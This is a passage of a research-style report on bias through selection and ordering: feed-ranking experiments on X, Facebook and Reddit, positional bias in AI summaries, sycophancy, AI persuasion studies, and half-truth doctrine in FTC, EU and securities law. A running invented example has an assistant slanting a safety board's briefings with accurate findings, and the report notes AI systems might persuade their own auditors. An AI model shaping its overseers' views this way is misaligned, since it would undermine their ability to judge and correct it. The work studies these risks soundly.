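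About three quarters of participants said that they had not noticed any effect on their use of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. People can therefore miss an influence even when they have agreed to take part in an experiment on their feeds. However, many of the posts expressed contempt for the other side, so a test of single posts could have caught them, unlike the safety board's findings. The researchers used such a test to decide which posts to move. Their experiment shows that position matters, but it doesn't show that reordering fair and accurate posts would change anybody's feelings.

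### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the browser method to Facebook, Reddit and X, and ran it for six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, three of which had won a competition among researchers. Two rankings only changed the order of posts and comments. Both moved up "bridging" content, which showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and one also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added or substituted posts, such as news from a politically varied list of reliable outlets.

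The five rankings together reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On the 100-degree scale, the gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The result was statistically significant by the usual threshold, but it was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test, and most of the others did not change significantly. The rankings had no detectable effect on participants' knowledge of the news, their well-being or their support for political violence.

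When the researchers examined the five rankings separately, only two had a significant effect on hostility. One inserted news, and the other moved bridging content up and toxic content down. Only moving bridging content up had no significant effect. This fits the result that Piccardi and colleagues got by pushing hostile posts out of sight. But with five comparisons of small effects, chance may have influenced which rankings reached significance. A ranking that narrowly misses significance may work about as well as one that narrowly reaches it.

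The experiment probably understates what a platform could do. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones saw the normal ranking there. It also couldn't change how other people wrote their posts. Stray and colleagues predict that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, partly because people who post for attention would adapt to it. Their sample may not represent users in general, though. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but the researchers excluded those who didn't keep it for a week and complete a survey.

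### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

Both browser experiments tested rankings designed by researchers. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking X was using. In the summer of 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed put some of those posts higher, hid others and added posts from accounts they didn't follow, so it combined selection, omission and order.

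The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching in either direction. The table compares those who switched with those who stayed on their original feed, in percentage points.

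| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. A small sample can't explain why switching it off had no significant effect, because that comparison involved about three times as many people. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. The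 effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Neither switch affected people's party allegiance or feelings about the other party.

To find out what the algorithm had changed, the researchers asked some participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. This gave them 268,532 posts from each feed. Conservative posts made up 34.2% of political posts in the algorithmic feed and 31.3% in the chronological one. Posts by news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts by political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one.

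A user would have had great difficulty noticing the conservative tilt. If posts were independent draws, she would have to classify about 2,100 political posts from each feed before a gap of 2.9 percentage points reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. About half the posts were political, so she would need over 4,000 posts from each feed. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day, and at that rate she would need about four weeks in each feed. She would need the chronological feed for comparison because the algorithmic feed does not show which posts it displaced.

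The results don't show that X set out to make its users more conservative. The algorithm favoured posts that attract attention. On average, the posts it showed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The experiment also took place about a year before Elon Musk, who owns X, endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. They think such effects depend on the owner's preferences, but their experiment can't distinguish a political preference from a commercial one.

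### Why experiments at Meta found no effect

The results from X were surprising because earlier and larger experiments had found nothing similar. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced the time and attention they gave the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Other experiments in the same programme hid reshared posts, removed political advertisements or showed people less from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues report that these had no effect on attitudes either. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, highlights the experiment on like-minded sources because it did not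 produce the fall in polarisation that many people had predicted.

Meta both funded and collaborated on the research on its platforms (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), which is a possible reason to doubt the results. But Gauthier and colleagues, who worked independently of X, also found no effect when they switched an algorithm off, so Meta's involvement is not needed to explain why its switch-off experiment found none.

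Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation based on whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still follow these accounts and see their posts. To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had started the study on that setting. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher among those assigned to the algorithm than among those who were not. Almost everyone in the Meta experiment had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so the algorithm's influence on whom they followed would have lasted after they switched to a chronological feed.

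Experiments in which people stop using a platform give some support to this explanation, because quitting also removes posts from accounts they already follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving during the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not reach the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

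The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off may reflect who was using each feed to begin with. X's default was the algorithm, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than other users. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for these differences, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured. For example, people who want control over what they read might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it. Testing this explanation properly would require an experiment that randomly assigned new users to a feed from their first day and later switched some of them.

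The experiments also changed the feed in different ways. A chronological feed removes any lean the ranking had, but it also moves thousands of posts in ways unrelated to politics, and hostile posts may still appear at the top. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to do harm. They argue that broader changes have more diffuse effects and are more likely to give mixed results. This could explain why they changed people's feelings towards the other party in one week, while Gauthier and colleagues found no change in those feelings after seven weeks.

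The researchers' choice of questions also matters. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and dislike of the other party are too rigid to change much over a few weeks, while opinions about a recent indictment or a foreign war may be less settled. They also cite search-engine research in which the order of results influenced people's political beliefs. A study that measures only polarisation could easily miss an algorithm's effect on what people think about current events.

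### How large the effects are and how long they last

In these experiments, rearranging a feed changed people's feelings and opinions slightly. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 degrees out of 100, and political opinions by a few percentage points. Piccardi and colleagues note that 2 degrees is about as much as American feelings towards the other party have cooled over three years. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because those feelings cooled by less than one degree a year.

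The invented safety board moved much further, from 50% to 94%, but the docket was its only source of information. Users of X have newspapers, friends and settled loyalties, and the ranking changes only part of what they read. The experiments therefore suggest that the simple arithmetic exaggerates the effect on people with other sources, though they can't show how far a lopsided docket would move a board that relies on it. Even a small average effect can matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, as Benn and Lazar's idea of stochastic manipulation implies.

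Less is known about how long the effects last. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended, too soon to show whether the warmer feelings persisted. When asked about their emotions while using X, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported being about 5 points angrier, but neither difference was significant in the survey after the experiment. Stray and colleagues found an effect that had lasted through months of use, and they think it would continue for as long as a platform kept the new ranking, but their finding doesn't show what would happen if the platform went back to the old one.

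The effect on whom people follow may last longest, because users who leave the algorithmic feed still follow the accounts they found through it until they unfollow them. Their chronological feed then shows every post from those accounts in order, and an auditor who checked only the order would find nothing wrong.

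## AI assistants that choose what people read

A social media feed rearranges posts, but users can still scroll down and read them. An AI assistant reads the sources and gives its user a few paragraphs in their place. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026) cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click the links below it.

Suppose the safety board asks an assistant what the tests show about the new AI system. The assistant searches the developer's files, then chooses which findings to include in its summary. It may also rank the board's options, and between meetings it decides which new results are urgent enough to send at once. Each step can introduce a bias that nobody intended.

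### Retrieving sources

An assistant can summarise only what its search returns. *MillStone* (2025) describes earlier experiments on which evidence language models favour. Relevance to the question mattered most, but rewriting a text to include statistics and quotations also raised its rank in AI-powered search. A preference for statistics, like ranking findings by their number of trials, could make a docket favour one side even though it does not depend on which side a finding supports.

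The resulting lists of sources are short. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counts an average of 14.7 cited sources per answer for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini, so three of the four cite about as many sources as the safety board has findings. A few websites can also supply a large share of the sources. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), one site accounts for 27.1% of the sources shown in Baidu's AI overviews, compared with 6.6% for the top site in Google's Chinese-language ones. The audit also warns that measuring how similar answers are doesn't reveal how similar their sources are, or vice versa.

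In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined 366,087 citations that twelve models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google gave to real users. About 9% were to news outlets. These news citations went mainly to a few outlets and leaned towards those whose stories Democrats share more than Republicans do, though the models rarely cited low-quality sources.

These audits record which articles an assistant cited, but not which articles it could have cited. If most of the good reporting on a question comes from left-leaning outlets, a fair sample of it will lean left too. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) finds that traditional and AI search engines all leaned left on its set of queries, so the lean isn't peculiar to AI. To show that an assistant had added a lean, an auditor would need to know which articles were available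 for each question as well as which ones were cited.

### Choosing what enters a summary

Language models often make more use of the beginning and end of a long input than of the middle. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which models answered questions most accurately when the relevant information came first or last. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), every untrained base model also neglected evidence from the middle of documents when summarizing, whereas the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole text in all but one data set. *ARC* (2025) reports a similar pattern, which was strongest in summaries of long legal cases. The reference summaries of those cases didn't show it, but those of a collection of scientific articles came closer to it.

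These studies measure what a summary covers, and a summary can underrepresent the middle of a file without containing a false sentence. This could make the summary lean to one side. In an invented example, the safety board's assistant receives all forty findings, with the twenty favourable ones first because the testers who produce them work faster. It includes each of the first ten findings with a probability of 40%, each of the middle twenty with 10%, and each of the last ten with 20%. On average its summary will contain five favourable findings and three unfavourable ones, enough to move the board from 50% to 80%. If the probability were 30% at both ends, the average would be four of each. A position effect produces a lean only when the order of the file is related to whether the findings are favourable.

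Real effects may be much smaller. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measures how closely summaries match each part of their source. Only 5.4% to 7.6% of summaries of Amazon reviews and 4.0% to 6.1% of summaries of news interviews favoured the beginning over the middle by at least 5%. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the effect varies with the model, the length of the input and the task, and cites research that found it marginal in practical retrieval. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution*, training on documents with their parts shuffled could weaken the bias, but it lowered the quality of the evidence and citations.

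*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) applies these concerns to parliamentary debates. It describes a possible remedy in which a model summarises each part separately and then combines the results. In earlier tests, this method had mixed success in preventing summaries from neglecting the middle of the text.

Some evidence favours AI summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that the source article supported about 83% of the sentences in AI news summaries. Most of the other sentences were imprecise or added context that was usually accurate. The summaries were also less partisan and less angry than the articles. But these findings cover only how AI summarises an article after someone has chosen it. A milder tone can also misrepresent a source. Govers and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found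 that AI summaries of polarised online discussions led readers to think the discussions were balanced. The docket of four favourable and four unfavourable findings likewise made the evidence look balanced when the pool held ten favourable and thirty unfavourable findings.

### Ranking options and deciding what to escalate

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which the order of the candidates affected language models' choices as judges, rankers or recommenders. An assistant that compares "release to everyone" with "hold for more tests" might therefore prefer whichever option it read first. A simple check is to repeat the comparison with the options in the opposite order.

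Writing style can also affect how an assistant ranks reports. In the *AI–AI bias* experiments, language models consistently preferred items described by other language models to items described by people. Human preferences were weaker and not always in the same direction. If the developer's engineers use AI to write up their results and outside critics don't, an assistant with this bias would rank the engineers' reports too high, even if every report were accurate.

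Escalation differs from the other steps because readers may draw conclusions from the absence of an alert. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studies clinicians who used an AI system that withheld uncertain predictions and told them when it did so. Withholding reduced the harm from overreliance on wrong predictions, but it increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. When a prediction was withheld, the clinicians decided differently than they would have without AI. A safety board that receives no alert for a month might similarly conclude that nothing has gone wrong, when the assistant has only judged that nothing was urgent.

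### User approval and operators' instructions

Developers often train models on users' ratings. A rating reflects how much a user liked an answer, but users usually can't tell what an answer left out. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) points to growing concern about *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. An assistant could be sycophantic without saying anything inaccurate. If board members who want to release the system give higher ratings to briefings that open with good news, training on those ratings will tend to make the model put good news first.

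Yang's data suggest that users might not correct such a lean. He analysed 1,534 cases in which a user compared two answers that both cited news and picked the one they preferred. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources was significantly associated with the user's choice. Training on such choices would therefore do little to remove a lean, though this result also gives no reason to think it would create one.

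*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a paper later published in *Science*, gives a clearer example of how optimisation changes content. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change a user's mind, then had it pick the best of at least twelve draft replies at each turn. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and added about one checkable claim to each, but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Nobody had told the model to prefer drafts with more claims or a smaller share of accurate ones. The model was selecting for persuasion, and selecting for user approval may favour different content.

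An operator, the organisation that deploys an assistant, can also bias what the assistant selects through its instructions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several ways a model can bias a text by selection, such as dwelling on a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits, or presenting a group's most extreme members as typical. An operator might ask for this openly, but an innocent instruction can have a similar effect. If the developer tells the safety board's assistant to report only confirmed results, the assistant will leave out early warnings because nobody has had time to confirm them.

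### What one-sided summaries do to readers

Several experiments have measured how AI-written texts change what people think. Xu, Dash and colleagues tested summaries on search pages (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Shu, Karell and colleagues tested accounts of historical events (*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, 2026), and Wang and colleagues tested summaries of product reviews. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed the 2025 experiments with a contest between models and people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). A difference in opinion between groups of readers is evidence about selection only if the texts they read were equally accurate.

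| Experiment | People | What the researchers varied | Did they hold accuracy constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 | Whether a search page had a summary, which side it took, and where it appeared | Partly: summaries added no claims to the search results, but some results were false |
| Shu and colleagues | 1,912 | Whether a historical account came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o | Yes, but wording varied along with selection |
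| Wang and colleagues | 278 | Whether a summary was positive or negative, and whether it came before or after reviews | No, though both orders used the same texts |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | The model, its training and its instructions | No, they measured accuracy afterwards |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | Whether the persuader was an AI system or a person | No, they measured accuracy afterwards |

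Xu and colleagues came closest to isolating selection. They made search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order: four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. They instructed GPT-4o to write 100-word summaries from these results, emphasising only the benefits or only the harms. All participants saw all twelve results, with either one summary or none.

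On a six-point scale, the summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than in the group without a summary, and the summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 60th. The summary of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but the summary of benefits had no significant effect on either. Moving the summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.26 points, but the same move had no significant effect for the summary of benefits.

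The summary should not have changed the view of anyone who read all twelve results carefully, because it contained nothing new. Participants may have given repeated claims extra weight. Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist has a similar effect when policy makers count a study twice because they heard of it from two people. Or participants may have read the summary and skimmed the rest. Those who saw a summary didn't spend significantly longer on the page, though it had about a hundred more words. The false search results don't explain the difference between groups, since the group without a summary saw them too. But a fact-checker could have found false claims in some of the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a summary of only true claims would have.

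Shu and colleagues used accurate texts. Their participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968, then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a five-point scale from conservative to liberal, people who read GPT-4o's default accounts gave answers 0.10 points more liberal than people who read Wikipedia's. Accounts GPT-4o wrote from a liberal perspective moved readers 0.21 points, and conservative accounts moved them 0.11 points the other way.

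GPT-4o wasn't asked to persuade anyone when it wrote its default accounts, so this is evidence that an account can lean one way without any aim to persuade and still pass a check for accuracy. It doesn't show how much of the lean came from the choice of facts and how much from the wording. The effect of the default accounts was also small, and it was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may lean differently.

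Wang and colleagues produced negative summaries by reversing the claims in real ones, so that a camera's fast autofocus became slow. We can therefore learn little about selection from their finding that negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. Their result on order is more useful, because participants saw the same kinds of text whichever came first. A summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. However, participants rated each product after every stage, and committing to an early rating may have strengthened their first impression.

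### Persuading people with many facts

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The models used eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 percentage points of persuasion.

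The researchers rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to lower that share. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and 78% when it used other strategies. The false claims don't seem to be what made these methods more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

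Accuracy checks would therefore leave much of the material in place. When told to use facts, that version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which at least about 15 were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, of which fewer than eight were accurate. Even if a perfect fact-checker deleted every false claim, the model, whose task was to argue for one side, would still give the reader about twice as many true claims as it did with the other strategies.

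This raises the question of which true claims the models chose. The experiments covered liberal and conservative positions on 707 issues, so models could evidently find facts for conflicting views. But the researchers counted and checked only the claims the models made, not the ones they could have made and left out. To isolate the effect of selection, an experiment would have to give two groups the same number of true claims. One group's claims would all come from one side, while the other's would be drawn fairly from a known pool.

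The 2026 experiments compared models with skilled human persuaders. The strongest of these were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models still moved people 4.6 points further. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had since been coached. In a separate test, models raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

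Across thirteen groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Participants judged accuracy poorly, as the share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had made things up. The researchers offer several explanations for the effect of quantity. Each claim may add a little weight, as each finding does for the safety board. A listener who hears more claims is also more likely to hear one that appeals to her, or she may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

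### From individual readers to an oversight body

None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI-selected briefing material on a committee or oversight body. Their participants read or chatted alone, mostly as paid volunteers with nothing at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems could persuade the people who audit them, but they didn't test it.

Some inferences still hold, since board members read their briefings as individuals. A one-sided briefing can plausibly sway some of them before they meet, and checking each sentence for accuracy would not reliably prevent this. Members may not notice the influence. Wang and colleagues' participants consistently rated reviews as more helpful than AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, readers trusted the summaries about equally, whichever side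 the summaries took.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to the board's briefing. Board members may know the subject well, and summaries of benefits had more influence on people less familiar with the issue, though summaries of harms showed no such pattern. A briefing is also a fixed text, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which moved people by about 7 points. But the board may depend on its briefing far more than a shopper depends on a summary of reviews.

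The experiments also don't show how discussion would affect the board. Members who have read different material can correct one another, but discussion can't supply a finding that the assistant left out of everyone's briefing. Agreeing with one another might make each member more confident. But an expert who remembers a missing test could lead the whole board to distrust the assistant.

The effect of a year of briefings is also unknown. Daniel Karell, senior author on the study of historical accounts, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that modest effects "could compound" with frequent use. Fading would limit this compounding. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, after a median of ten months.

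If the effects of briefings faded at those rates and added up, twelve monthly briefings would leave the board with three or four times the effect of one. The board in the year-long example forgets nothing, so its odds multiply every month. A real board might keep minutes and reread old briefings, which would slow the fading. And if it votes on the day it reads a briefing, later fading won't reverse its decision.

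## Half-truths and overall impression in consumer and securities law

Sellers can mislead buyers with accurate statements, and lawmakers and courts developed tests for this long before AI systems wrote briefings. Under these tests, an advertisement or a company filing can break the law even if every sentence in it is true. The tests wouldn't ordinarily cover a briefing for a safety board, because the board isn't buying a product or shares, but they show what the law can require of someone who chooses which true facts to present.

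### Net impression in US consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a policy statement to Congress, the FTC (1983) drew three conditions for deception from earlier cases. First, a seller must make a representation, leave something out or follow a practice that is likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled.

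The FTC decides what an advertisement conveys by its *net impression*, the overall message a reasonable consumer would take from it. The agency's policy statement quotes a 1963 court ruling that the FTC should view "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A later FTC statement (2016) applies the same test to an advertisement's format.

The classic case on misleading with true claims is *P. Lorillard Co. v. FTC* (1950). *Reader's Digest* had published laboratory tests of leading cigarettes and concluded that the differences between brands were too small to matter to smokers. Old Gold had the least nicotine, tars and resins, by a trivial margin. Its maker advertised the ranking, which a fact-checker would have found accurate against the article, but left out the conclusion. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against the advertisements because smokers would conclude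 from them the opposite of what the article had found.

Two other cases in the FTC's 1983 statement concern order and selection. Listerine's label stated that the mouthwash "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact", then immediately recommended it for colds and the sore throats they cause. The FTC held that putting the two statements together conveyed that Listerine could prevent or cure colds because it killed germs. Litton Industries advertised surveys of independent service technicians, but the surveys covered only agencies that Litton had authorised. Small print disclosed this, but the FTC held that the disclosure didn't correct the headline. Even if Litton had reported the technicians' answers perfectly, the sample could still have favoured the company.

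The reasonable-consumer standard limits what the FTC can object to. A seller of Danish pastry isn't liable just because a few people think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Leaving out information isn't always deceptive either, even if consumers would benefit from having it. When a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group, so it would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Under the same approach, a safety board of experts would get less protection against a slanted docket if an expert ought to notice the slant.

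### Misleading omissions in EU law

Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers misleading omissions. A trader's practice is misleading if it leaves out material information, which the average consumer needs in the context to make an informed transactional decision. The omission must also cause or be likely to cause him to make a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made.

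Suppose a company advertises broadband at €20 a month without mentioning that the price doubles after three months. The advertised price is correct, but consumers need the later price to compare offers, and some who sign up would have chosen another company if they had known it. Their choice is a transactional decision, a term that covers whether, how and on what terms to buy something, including a decision not to act. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that the term also covers directly related decisions, such as whether to enter a shop.

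Under Article 7, a trader can commit a misleading omission even if he leaves nothing out, by hiding material information or giving it in an unclear or *untimely* way, if this is likely to change the consumer's decision. The provision therefore covers some uses of order. If the broadband company reveals the later price only after the customer has signed, he gets all the facts, but too late to use them. The safety board was in a similar position when it stopped reading after four favourable findings, because the unfavourable ones were further down the folder.

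Article 7 also requires authorities to take account of limits on space or time, and of anything the trader did to supply the information by other means. A small online banner can't hold a full contract, but it can link to one. An agenda setter with room for eight findings could likewise point to an annex containing the other thirty-two, though the annex would help only if the board had time to read it.

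A 2019 amendment extended Article 7 to rankings. If a website lets consumers search for products from different sellers, the main parameters that determine the ranking and their relative importance count as material information. This resembles the disclosure duty that the Civil Aeronautics Board placed on airline reservation systems in 1984. Shoppers can learn how the site ranks products in general, but not whether a particular list favours one seller.

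### What an opinion implies: *Omnicare*

Before a US company offers shares to the public, it must usually file a registration statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the shares sue if the filing contains an untrue statement of material fact. They can also sue if it omits a material fact that the law requires it to include, or one needed to keep the rest of the filing from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

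In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied Section 11 to statements of opinion. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing-home residents, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares then sued. They accepted that its belief was honest, but pointed out that one of its lawyers had warned that a contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability.

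The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead through what the company leaves out. A reasonable investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects that the company has made some meaningful legal inquiry and that its opinion fits fairly with the information it has. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement misleads her unless the company discloses this.

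But a company doesn't have to disclose every contrary fact. The Court imagined a company that doesn't mention one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six more senior colleagues had approved. Leaving this out wouldn't make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer proved right, because investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting facts. Investors also read an opinion together with the caveats around it, and Omnicare had mentioned legal action against drug manufacturers and warned that courts might interpret the law differently. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone, leaving the lower courts to determine whether the funds had identified a specific missing fact that made the opinion misleading in context.

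Liability under Section 11 extends to innocent omissions, so a court can apply it without deciding whether manipulation requires intent. The court assesses what a reasonable reader would infer from a filing and whether the facts fit that inference. It could assess a filing drafted by an AI system in the same way.

### Half-truths and silence: *Macquarie*

A *half-truth* is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A *pure omission* is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the difference in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) with a child who has eaten a whole cake. It is a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, and a half-truth if he tells them that he had dessert.

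Macquarie owned a company that stored liquids in large terminals, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations body, adopted a rule that would limit sulphur in shipping fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

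Moab Partners sued under Rule 10b-5(b), a fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule forbids making untrue statements of material fact or omitting a material fact needed to make "the statements made" not misleading. Moab relied on a separate regulation, Item 303, which requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their income. An appeals court held that failing to report such a trend could by itself support a fraud claim.

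The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that nobody can decide whether an omission makes a statement misleading without first identifying the statement. It contrasted the rule with Section 11, in which Congress expressly made companies liable for leaving out facts "required to be stated". Moab and the US government argued that investors know about Item 303 and so take silence to mean there is no such trend to report. The Court answered that this argument would turn every missing disclosure into a half-truth and make the words "statements made" superfluous.

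After the ruling, investors can still sue if a breach of Item 303 turns a company's statement into a half-truth, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself. The Court didn't decide whether Macquarie's statements were half-truths, though Moab insisted that they were. Still, Labaton's *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, a law firm's commentary for investors' lawyers, warns that the ruling could encourage companies to stay silent about troubling subjects. By saying nothing about a new shipping rule, for example, a company may avoid the half-truth claim it would risk by saying a little.

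### When a docket becomes a half-truth

By analogy, whether the safety board's docket of six favourable and two unfavourable findings is a half-truth depends on what it conveys about the other thirty-two. If the docket is titled "The developer's case for release", the board has no reason to take the eight findings for a fair sample, so leaving out unfavourable ones doesn't contradict anything the title led the board to expect.

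Suppose the agenda setter adds, "We believe the test results support release." By the reasoning in *Omnicare*, this opinion implies that it fairly fits the information the agenda setter has. It fits poorly, because the pool is evenly split between favourable and unfavourable findings of equal weight. The eighteen omitted unfavourable findings count against the opinion far more than the doubts of one junior lawyer whom six senior colleagues outvoted. The opinion is therefore a half-truth, even if the agenda setter sincerely holds it.

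The hardest case is a docket that contains eight accurate findings but no title or covering sentence. Omitting another test's finding that the system sometimes ignored an order to stop doesn't make the data-leak finding less accurate or complete. Somebody who complained about the omission would have to argue that presenting the eight findings as the board's briefing is itself a statement that they are representative. *Macquarie* doesn't resolve this, because the U.S. Supreme Court declined to define "statements made".

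Two decisions in the FTC's 1983 statement suggest that whether silence misleads depends on what buyers assume. In *Peacock Buick*, a dealer sold late-model used cars without revealing their previous use. The FTC held that some buyers who paid close to the list price would assume that nobody had used the car in a way that might substantially reduce its value, so the dealer's silence could mislead them without any false statement. In *Leonard Porter*, the FTC dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods on sale in Alaska. Its lawyers had no evidence for their claim that buyers would take the goods for the handmade work of Alaska Natives.

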